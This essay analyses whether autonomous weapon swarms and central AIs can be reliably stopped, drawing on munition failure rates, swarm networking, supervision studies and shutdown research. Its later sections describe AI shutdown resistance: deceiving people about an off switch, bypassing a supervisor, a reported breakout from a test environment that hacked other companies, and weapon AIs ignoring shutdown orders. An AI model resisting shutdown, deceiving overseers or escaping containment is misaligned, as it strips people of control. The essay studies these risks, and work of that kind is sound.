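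The Pentagon put the failure rate of the mines' self-destruct mechanism at one in 10,000. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none had remained live. In 2002 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, compared that rate with results from the 1991 Gulf War. American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines, so at that rate about 12 should have been left unexploded. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977.

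Even if no more were found anywhere else, that would be a failure rate of about 1.7 per cent. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors' draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. It also questioned the contractor's figures, and had some reason to, because the contractor listed 746 mines of one artillery-fired type when American forces had reported firing only 432. But even if all 746 were a mistake, the remaining 1,231 would be about a hundred times as many as the official rate implies.

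Some of the mines may never have armed, so the total may overstate the danger. But the Army's own field manual gave a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, and a later Army study found more than 7 per cent for one type. The GAO also reports that mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. Members of the clearance teams believed they had seen mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

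According to the Pentagon, all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design. The GAO points out that they could therefore all fail in similar ways.

Cluster munitions have a similar record. The M85 is an Israeli-designed bomblet that artillery shells scatter in large numbers. It should explode when it lands, and it has a self-destruct mechanism in case it doesn't. Inter Press Service reports that the manufacturers claimed a failure rate of less than 1 per cent, while independent studies in realistic conditions found 5 to 10 per cent. *M85* (2007), a study by Norwegian People's Aid with a Norwegian defence laboratory and a bomb disposal consultancy, put the rate in combat at about 10 per cent.

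| Munition | Promised failure rate | Observed failure rate | Promised duds per 10,000 | Observed duds per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American self-destructing mines, Gulf War | 0.01% | at least 1.7%, if the contractor counted correctly | 1 | about 170 |
| M85 bomblets in combat | under 1% | about 10% | under 100 | about 1,000 |

Even the promised failure rates leave many unexploded weapons when large numbers are fired. According to Norwegian People's Aid, British forces fired about 100,000 M85 bomblets at Basra in 2003. A 1 per cent failure rate would have left 1,000 unexploded, and a 10 per cent rate would have left 10,000. The organisation also points out that when governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, they did not exempt those with self-destruct mechanisms.

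A dud that never armed can still be dangerous. Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* describes Norwegian trials in which testers put unarmed duds into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. About 24 per cent exploded.

These rates don't apply directly to drones, which stop searching for targets when the battery runs out, even if every other mechanism fails. A drone's warhead may survive the landing, though. If 2 per cent of 10,000 attack drones came down with live warheads, 200 bombs would be left lying in fields and on roofs. An order to return would not help, because those drones could no longer fly.

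## Stopping every one of many machines

Those 200 leftover bombs would come from a fleet in which 98 per cent of the drones worked properly. The argument's fourth premise, that some machines get through because defenders must stop many of them one by one, relies on the same arithmetic. But the premise assumes that the machines fail independently, and it leaves out how much harm the remaining machines can do.

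### The chance that at least one keeps going

Suppose each machine fails to stop with probability q, independently of the others. Stopping can mean obeying a recall, shutting itself down or being hit by a defender's missile. Each machine stops with probability 1 − q, so all N machines stop with probability (1 − q)^N, and at least one keeps going with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Machines | Average number of failures if q is 1% | Chance of at least one failure if q is 1% | Chance of at least one failure if q is 0.001% |
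|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | just under 1% |

To keep the risk that at least one of 1,000 machines fails to stop below 1 per cent, (1 − q)^1000 must be more than 0.99, where q is each machine's chance of failing. This means q must be below about 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000. Dividing the acceptable risk by the number of machines gives a good approximation of this limit, so 10,000 machines would need a failure rate of about one in a million.

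It is very hard to show that a weapon stops this reliably. The Pentagon's figure for its self-destructing mines was one failure in 10,000, which would still mean a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 mines. Its tests of almost 67,000 mines left none live, but that result rules out only failure rates above about one in 22,000, with 95 per cent confidence (the usual rule divides three by the number of tests). Testers would need to try about 300,000 mines without a failure to rule out rates above one in 100,000. The clearance of Kuwait also suggests that mines fail more often in war than in tests.

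Some machines will probably get through, as the premise says, but how much that matters depends on the weapon. If ten out of 1,000 small drones fail to respond to a recall, it has still prevented 99 per cent of the attacks. With 1,000 nuclear missiles, a destruct command that fails on just one may leave a city destroyed.

### One fault in every machine

Machines that run the same software often have the same faults. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a bug disables the stop mechanism in all 1,000 machines, and that otherwise every machine stops. The average number of failures is still ten, but the actual number is always either zero or 1,000.

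| How 1,000 machines fail | Average number of failures | Chance that none fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% each | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Together, with a 1% chance of a shared fault | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| A mixture: 0.1% chance of a shared fault, otherwise 0.9% each | about 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If the machines' stop mechanisms fail independently, between three and 20 machines keep going in more than 99 of every 100 attempts, so defenders can plan for that number. If the failures come from a shared fault, defenders usually need to do nothing, but in one attempt in 100 they face the whole fleet. The same is true of a single controller whose off switch fails 1 per cent of the time. Giving each machine its own stop mechanism makes it almost certain that some machines will keep going, but almost impossible that all of them will, as long as the mechanisms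 don't share a fault.

Common-cause failures happen even in expensive, well-tested machines. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. If each aircraft had a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, independent of the others, the chance of all eight failing would have been one in ten million billion.

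A shared weakness can also help the people under attack. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn points out that a weapon may recognise a tank on a sunny day but not in fog or when a tree half hides it, and that stickers on a stop sign have fooled a self-driving car. He thinks unreliable weapons may favour defenders, who have more control over the ground where the fighting takes place. A disguise that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same software, so defenders might not have to stop them one by one. But they have to find the weakness in time, and the attacker may correct it before the next wave.

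A manufacturer could install different software in different batches of drones, so that no single bug or disguise affected them all. That would make a mass malfunction less likely, but it would also take away the defenders' best chance of stopping the whole fleet at once.

### Harm done before anyone corrects the fault

Scharre's 2016 study of operational risk is mainly about what happens between the start of a fault and its correction. He calls the harm a faulty weapon could do in that time its damage potential. This depends on how powerful the weapon is, what it attacks, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel. He argues that commanders should add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once, because identical weapons tend to have identical flaws.

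Suppose 50 drones each carry four missiles, and a software update makes them mistake fuel lorries for missile launchers. Each drone fires as soon as it arrives and then every ten minutes. If a person has to approve every shot from a picture, that person may spot the mistake in the first picture, before any drone fires. If people only supervise, and need 15 minutes to notice the mistake and broadcast a stop order, the drones fire 100 missiles. If nobody can contact the drones, they fire all 200.

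Engineers can't be sure of removing every such fault beforehand. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but testers can't try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones. NASA removed practically all the errors from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the process took teams of engineers an enormous amount of work.

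Testing each machine separately can also miss faults that appear only when many machines interact. Klare quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence about "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between such weapons on the battlefield.

Scharre worries about the rare case in which a whole fleet of autonomous weapons fails at once. This could happen even if the weapons made fewer mistakes on average than people do, as the table of shared and independent failures shows. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties, and Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one a person controls.

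Another reply is that human supervisors are a poor safeguard. Scharre's own account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports this. Several things went wrong within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover one closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another that had stuck open. He also compares some supervisors to a passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast traffic, and says this gives them only "the illusion of control". Still, a supervisor who acts too late to prevent the first wrong attack may prevent many later ones.

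The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that the risk of weapons rapidly attacking their own side also encourages militaries to keep people in the chain of decisions. That incentive hardly applies to a cheap one-way drone aimed at a distant city.

Scharre's argument is strongest for reusable weapons with plenty of ammunition. A single-use drone, by contrast, can make only one wrong attack. He also considers the risk manageable for very simple weapons in controlled settings. The Zaporizhzhia case involved about six drones and the Bakhmut case about ten, far too few to show how a large fleet would fail.

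### How a stop order spreads through a swarm

In a coordinated swarm, an operator may need to send the stop order to only one machine, because the machines can pass it on to each other. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this process, called rumour spreading. In each round, every machine that has the order sends it to one other machine, chosen at random. Some of these messages go to machines that already have the order.

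At first, few messages are wasted on machines that are already informed, so the number of informed machines roughly doubles each round. Reaching 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 rounds, or about ten. Near the end, most messages are wasted. If almost all of the 1,000 machines are sending, the chance that they all miss a particular uninformed machine is about 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. The number of uninformed machines therefore falls to about 37 per cent of its previous value each round, and informing the last ones takes about ln 1,000 rounds, or seven.

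Together that makes about 17 rounds. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) gives a more exact average of log₂ N + ln N + 1.18 rounds for N machines, or about 18 rounds for 1,000 machines. About 560 of the 1,000 would have received the stop message after ten rounds and about 950 after 13, so the last 50 take about five rounds, compared with three for the roughly 400 before them. Ten thousand machines would need only about six more rounds than 1,000.

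Lost messages slow the spread of an order but don't stop it. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) gives a formula for the number of rounds needed when messages fail at random. If half of them fail, an order takes about 31 rounds to reach 1,000 machines, compared with 18 if none fail. At one round per second, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover about 900 metres in 18 rounds and about 1.5 kilometres in 31.

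In both calculations, any machine can contact any other. Real drones may reach only those nearby. If each could reach only the drones next to it, an order starting at one end of a line of 1,000 would have to make 999 hops. But a drone can radio all its neighbours at once, which is quicker than calling them one at a time. If the operator's transmitter covers the whole swarm, a single broadcast could deliver the order to every drone.

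A drone that receives a stop order should also relay it several times before coming down, because a drone that crashes immediately can't pass the order to its neighbours. It should check the commander's digital signature before relaying anything, since a forged order would spread just as fast as a real one.

### When jamming splits the swarm

Jamming can block an order as well as slow it down. In the earlier example, the four drones A, B, C and D are each in contact only with the drones next to them. If a jammer cuts the connection between B and C, an order that reaches A spreads to B but not to C or D, however often A and B repeat it.

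In a large swarm, engineers can detect such a split with a matrix called the Laplacian. It has a row and a column for each drone, with the drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two drones are in contact. From this matrix they calculate a set of numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of separate groups. The four drones in a line give 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, which means they form one group. Removing the connection between B and C changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0, 2 and 2, which means there are now two groups.

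*Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) tests a drone network that has suddenly lost many of its members, where the remaining drones have to move until the separate groups are back in contact. Restoring contact could help a late stop order spread, provided that drones that have already received it are still flying and repeating it.

How easily a swarm splits depends on how its drones are connected. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that one disrupted link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole network. In a line of drones, one broken link cuts the swarm in two. If each drone is in contact with ten others, an order can take many other routes. High-flying relay drones can add more routes, but *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) notes that losing a relay can also split the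 swarm. It describes swarms that don't communicate at all as "inherently immune to jamming", though they coordinate less efficiently. Machines in such swarms also don't pass stop orders to one another.

If the network splits, whole groups of machines can miss the stop order together. Suppose jamming divides 1,000 drones into four groups of 250, and the operator can reach only one. The order spreads through that group in about 15 rounds, while the other 750 drones carry on. Whether they stop depends on what they are programmed to do when they lose contact. If each drone breaks off after a few minutes without contact from its operator, the split only delays the stop. But the drones must count only messages from the operator as contact, because otherwise an isolated group could keep going on messages from its own members.

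### One person and a hundred robots

Somebody still has to notice that the swarm needs stopping. The survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) compares tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Approving weapon releases one after another takes twice as much effort for twice as many robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for 1,000, if the robots can divide up the area and avoid collisions on their own. Effort can also grow faster than the number of robots, for example when an operator has to coordinate several robots pushing the same box.

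Ordering every machine to stop takes one action, like drawing the area on the map, but working out which machines have gone wrong is more like approving each shot, because each machine has to be checked. In one experiment covered by the survey, operators did just as well with a swarm's average position and direction as with the position of every robot. That is encouraging for steering, but the average would hardly change if one drone out of 1,000 flew off towards a village.

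An order can also do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a field in search of 40 targets. Each robot's heading was initially off from the ordered direction, often by a wide margin, and the robot gradually corrected it by averaging it with its neighbours' headings. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so the robots needed to stay in a group.

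With no delay, people gave an average of 28 commands and found about 20 targets. With a ten-second delay each way, they gave 18 commands and found about 17 targets, but their robots stayed better connected. Each new command brought back the errors in the robots' headings, so a rapid series of commands could scatter the group. People who had to wait for the results of one command gave the robots more time to settle before the next.

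The researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence", and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015) that people can learn to judge the right moment roughly. A suitable display helps them do so.

These results are not a reason to delay a stop order, because the harmful commands in the 2012 experiment changed the robots' direction, while the stop command switched off their motors. However, an operator who sees a swarm heading the wrong way may first try several quick corrections, which could split it into groups that a later stop order can't reach.

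The largest field test of one person supervising a swarm took place under OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes exercises at a mock town in Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main test days, a commander in a virtual reality headset supervised 81 to 93 real vehicles, mostly small drones, and at least 30 simulated ones. The vehicles searched buildings for printed tags that stood for bombs, enemies and civilians.

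Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, as overload. On a day when important visitors were watching, the share was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemies had disabled and how many needed new batteries.

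Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Their evidence supports this for two people who had helped develop the system and used it every week, but it is weaker for an ordinary soldier under fire. The headset also had no room for an eye tracker, so the software filled in a typical value for visual workload, which may have been the heaviest part of the job.

The longest overload, at three and a half minutes, is the most relevant finding for stopping a swarm, because an operator who has sent a stop order also needs to know which machines are still active. In the earlier missile example, noticing, deciding and recalling took that long in total. The vehicles, which communicated through a mobile phone network and a central dispatcher, also regularly lost contact when they had no clear line to the base station. On one windy day, the team had to restart the network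 repeatedly for an hour and a half.

More recent work has tried to reduce the operator's burden. In the user study in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm through a helper robot that herded it like a sheepdog. Their workload was lower and they performed better when they gave the helper whole tasks than when they drove it by hand. They also wanted to be able to take over directly if the swarm split or scattered. The study was not a military trial, and nobody jammed the controls. *A review of human swarm interaction* identifies degraded communications, when stopping an armed swarm would be hardest, as an area needing more research.

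### Shooting machines down

Defenders who can't send the machines a message to stop have to destroy them. In April 2024, when Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, the Israeli military said that it and its allies had intercepted 99 per cent of them. That is an exceptionally good result, and the defenders had hours of warning about the drones and help from several other countries' forces. At the same rate, about ten machines would still get through in an attack by 1,000.

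Sustained attacks are harder to stop. If Ukraine had stopped 99 per cent of the 5,300 Shahed-type drones that Russia used in October 2025, 53 would still have got through. At 90 per cent, 530 would have got through.

Defenders can improve their chances by trying again. Suppose each attempt destroys a drone 90 per cent of the time, independently of earlier attempts. Five attempts would all miss a given drone once in 100,000 times, which is the reliability needed to keep the risk of any of 1,000 drones getting through below 1 per cent. If the defenders fire again only at the drones they have missed, they need about 1,111 attempts on average, rather than 5,000. But they need time for five attempts at the same drone, and the attempts may not be independent. Drones that fly below radar coverage can escape every attempt for the same reason.

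Ammunition sets a harder limit. If 100 drones arrive together and a battery has 64 single-use interceptors, at least 36 drones will get past it, even if every interceptor hits. An attacker who knows this can gather enough drones to use up the interceptors before sending anything more valuable.

The cost depends on what the defenders fire. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, while a Shahed-type drone is usually estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000. Firing 1,111 Patriots would therefore cost about $4.4 billion to stop drones worth at most $50 million. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, so 1,111 at $3,000 would cost about $3.3 million. Kallenborn expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones, because they don't have to travel far and can operate in a place their designers know. Cheap drones can overwhelm a defence that relies on expensive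 missiles, but they don't have the same advantage over cheap interceptors.

### Running out or making more

Every weapon discussed so far eventually stops, even if no one stops it. The drones in the DARPA exercises flew for only 10 to 20 minutes at a time, and people changed their batteries by hand. Without new batteries, every drone would have been on the ground within about 20 minutes, however badly the network was working.

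The harm that weapons can do after a failed recall is limited because they can't multiply. If ten out of 1,000 single-use drones keep going, they can make at most ten attacks. Mines last much longer, but they don't multiply either. For such weapons, the number left over and the harm each can do matter more than whether every one was stopped.

Machines that could copy themselves would change this. Suppose each one could build one copy a month. If people destroyed 990 out of 1,000 and then stopped looking, the remaining ten would number 1,280 after seven months. A single survivor would become 1,024 in ten months. "At least one" would then be the right standard, because missing one machine could eventually restore the original number.

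People would not necessarily have to destroy every machine at once, however, if they could destroy machines faster than the machines reproduce. Suppose each machine either makes one copy of itself, so that there are two, or is lost before it can. If more than half of each generation is lost before copying, the population eventually dies out. If only 40 per cent is lost, each surviving machine's line has a two-thirds chance of dying out. With ten survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 2 per cent (two-thirds multiplied by itself ten times), so the machines would almost certainly persist.

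No existing weapon can replace its own losses without human help. A drone needs motors, batteries, explosives and computer chips, which come from many factories and mines, and people can interrupt that supply at many points. Machines would have to run much of an industrial economy before they could build their own replacements. Until they can, it may be impossible to stop every one of a thousand independent drones during an attack, but the drones can't continue it for long unless people keep supplying more.

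## Switching off a single central AI

The argument's fifth premise, that people can switch off a central AI at one place, is supported mainly by the fact that the AI needs supplies, just as drones do. Today's most capable AI models run on racks of specialised chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and constant cooling. The models reach the outside world only through network connections. Their owner can disconnect the network, turn off the chips or cut the power even if the AI doesn't obey commands.

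Unlike a recall, cutting the power doesn't depend on a message getting through or on the machine accepting it as genuine. Someone with the authority to cut the power still has to learn of the problem in time.

Turning off a central AI may take more than one switch, though. Data centres usually have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, so the owner has to turn those off too. A large service may also run in several data centres at once. People under attack by another country's AI can't walk in and turn it off, but they can bomb the data centre. It is easier to find than a thousand small drones in flight, but it may be deep inside enemy territory and well defended.

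### A stop order that takes 35 seconds

An owner would usually stop a model through software before cutting its power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company guards against dangerous behaviour by its models, from training to public release. One safeguard is a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model, such as a training run or a test. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

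The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. A separate AI model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it detects a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. A job must repeatedly send requests to the company's computers to run the model. The computers check the job's permission at each request and reject the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store recent permissions instead of looking them up again for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

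If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again. Most armies would reject this "stop unless told to continue" design for a drone, because an enemy could trigger it with a jammer. OpenAI can accept it because a false stop would lose the company only some research time. If the same AI were directing a country's air defences, a false stop could leave a city unprotected, so its owner would be tempted to let it keep running when the control system failed, which would make it harder to stop.

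The 35 seconds also start only after a person or the monitoring model decides to intervene. If the AI were steering drones at 180 kilometres an hour, they would fly 1.75 kilometres in that time, in addition to the distance they covered before anyone noticed the problem.

Halting a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures keep the model on computers that OpenAI can turn off. By August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to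 introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website.

### Why an AI might resist

All of this assumes the AI does nothing to prevent its shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of disobedience. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thinks this would add only slight difficulty for a superintelligence.

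An AI might resist being switched off, even without a fear of death, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which very different final goals can give an AI reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as protecting itself or gaining resources.

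Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this reasoning needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on would then help with some goals and harm others, so its behaviour would depend on how much weight it gave to each. The argument is weaker still for disasters that threaten humanity, because they would also ruin many of the AI's own goals, such as fetching coffee for people.

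Researchers have found that some existing models interfere with attempts to shut them down, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to support predictions of a catastrophe.

Thorstad's objections are weaker for an AI that commands weapons. Its owner would want it to survive enemy attempts to disable it, so engineers might deliberately give it spare computers, backup power and orders to ignore suspicious shutdown commands. The AI would then have to distinguish its rightful commanders from impostors. If it mistook its owner's shutdown command for an enemy's, it could use these defenses against its owner, even if it had no goals of its own.

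### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines whether an AI could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it continue or switch it off.

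Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, the human permits the good action and prevents the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better than acting by 8, the average harm the human prevents, and better than switching off by 6, the average benefit the robot would lose by switching off.

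Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, waiting for the human's decision is the robot's best choice as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad and the human always chooses correctly. The robot accepts being switched off because it can infer from the human's decision that the action would have been harmful. It would still have a reason to protect itself against lightning, because a strike that disabled it would give it no information about the action.

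Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not apply their game to weapons, so this example is an extension of it. A drone with no receiver can't wait for an answer, so it can only attack, for an average of −2, or hold its fire, for 0. Holding fire is the better choice, but it prevents every right attack as well as every wrong one, so the best available result falls from 6 to 0.

A poor control link would still be worth having in this example. If jamming blocked the human's answer half the time, and the drone held its fire whenever it received no answer, waiting would be worth 3 on average, which is better than either alternative.

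The link adds less if the drone is better at recognising targets. If the drone is right 95 per cent of the time, attacking without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and waiting for an answer is worth 9.5. The link now adds only 1 point, and it has to work about nine times in ten to be worth waiting for. This is one reason an army that trusts its target recognition may do without human approval. But if that trust is misplaced, and the drone is right only 60 per cent of the time in bad weather, each attack in those conditions is worth −2 on average, although the army expects 8.5.

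### When waiting stops being the best choice

The case for waiting depends on how often the human makes mistakes. If the human is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the action is good or bad, then the more confident the AI is, the fewer mistakes it takes before waiting is no longer the best choice.

| The AI's estimate that the action is good | Average if it acts at once | Average if it waits for a human who is never wrong | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best | What the AI does beyond that rate |
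|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any errors at all | Acts without asking |

An unsure AI that stops trusting its supervisor turns itself off, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas a confident AI bypasses its supervisor. Doing so may be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger a big red off switch. But it is dangerous if the AI is wrongly confident. An AI that commanded weapons could easily conclude that its supervisors were wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, since people under fire must approve targets within seconds from poor images.

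The researchers modelled human error a little differently, assuming that a person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making an AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an AI less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as an AI commanding many weapons would.

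The game also gives the robot only one decision and one source of information, the human's choice. If the robot could learn what the human wants from another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. The game assumes that the robot aims from the start to do what is best for the human, so the proof does not apply to an AI whose training has given it some other aim.

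### An AI that accepts correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would require of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. It should build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should do its job well.

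It is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. A drone that compares camera pictures with a list of targets has no information about the button, so it cannot try to prevent shutdown. Shutdown becomes difficult when an AI is capable enough to consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it.

One approach is to reward the AI for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the AI values finishing its work at 10 and expects people to press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. It could deceive them to lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9.

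| Reward for shutting down | Average if it leaves people alone | Average if it makes pressing less likely | Average if it makes pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

The AI does best by deceiving people so that they don't press the button if there is no reward, and by getting them to press it if the reward is 30. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be very dangerous, because an AI that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it. In this example, the AI does best by leaving people alone if the reward is between about 7.75 and 10.25, because it loses some of the value of its work by deceiving them. If it lost nothing, only a reward equal to the value of its work, here 10, would leave it with no reason to interfere.

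Armstrong calls this balance utility indifference. It needs careful tuning, and the reward has to change whenever the AI's expectations about its work change. An indifferent AI also has no reason to repair a broken button or warn anyone about it. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that would do both, and concluded in 2015 that none of the proposals they had examined met all their requirements.

They also reject simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a clever AI would search for ways round the penalties. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns the bread. A sensible engineer would fix the heating instead.

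The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result, which Thorstad explains. If an AI prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed to what it expects when it is, the AI will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an AI with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The proof rests on six assumptions about how the AI makes choices, including that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

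Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption, and gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and plainly wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. He distinguishes what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers once he has asked. Similarly, soldiers who want to win a battle may still stop firing when ordered to. An AI might likewise prefer to continue its work until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out such an AI, but it means that designers can't rely on ordinary preferences about outcomes to produce one.

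*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes another design, in which an AI's preferences about its task do not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or vice versa. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. *Shutdown-seeking AI* acknowledges that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but treats this problem as less serious than Soares and colleagues do. The problem would be more serious with an AI in charge of missiles, which could attack the wrong city so that people would shut it down.

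Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem come with a high "safety tax", meaning they make the AI less capable. A company might accept this loss of capability in a research model, but an army has much less reason to accept it if it expects its enemy's AI to be unrestricted.

### One AI in charge of every weapon

Central control would be most appealing if a single superintelligence supervised all the world's weapons. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own power. The decision-maker could be a world government or an AI. If it controlled every weapon, it could halt all of them, on both sides of a war, with a single order. It could also refuse to launch weapons that have no receiver, so that every weapon in the air could still be recalled.

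A single error or takeover could also affect every weapon. Software faults already pose this risk in fleets of identical drones. The generals who opposed destruct codes for nuclear missiles feared that someone who stole the codes could disable their whole arsenal. Someone who took over a central AI could do much worse by ordering the weapons to attack.

If a single central AI ignored an order to stop, there would also be nobody left to intervene. Suppose ten countries each have an AI that commands their weapons, and each AI has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring the order. The chance that at least one ignores it is almost 10 per cent, but if one does, the other nine countries still have weapons they can use to destroy its data centres. A single central AI has only a 1 per cent chance of ignoring the order, but if it does, it already controls every weapon that people might have used against it.

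Even if people do manage to switch off a central AI, the effect depends on what its weapons do when its messages stop.

| Arrangement | What happens when people switch off the central AI |
|---|---|
| The weapons need its permission to continue | They stop soon afterwards |
| The weapons carry on when they lose contact | Those already launched continue, perhaps coordinating among themselves |
| Copies of the AI run on other computers | The copies may continue to command the weapons |
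| The AI has launched independent weapons | Those weapons continue, but it launches no more |

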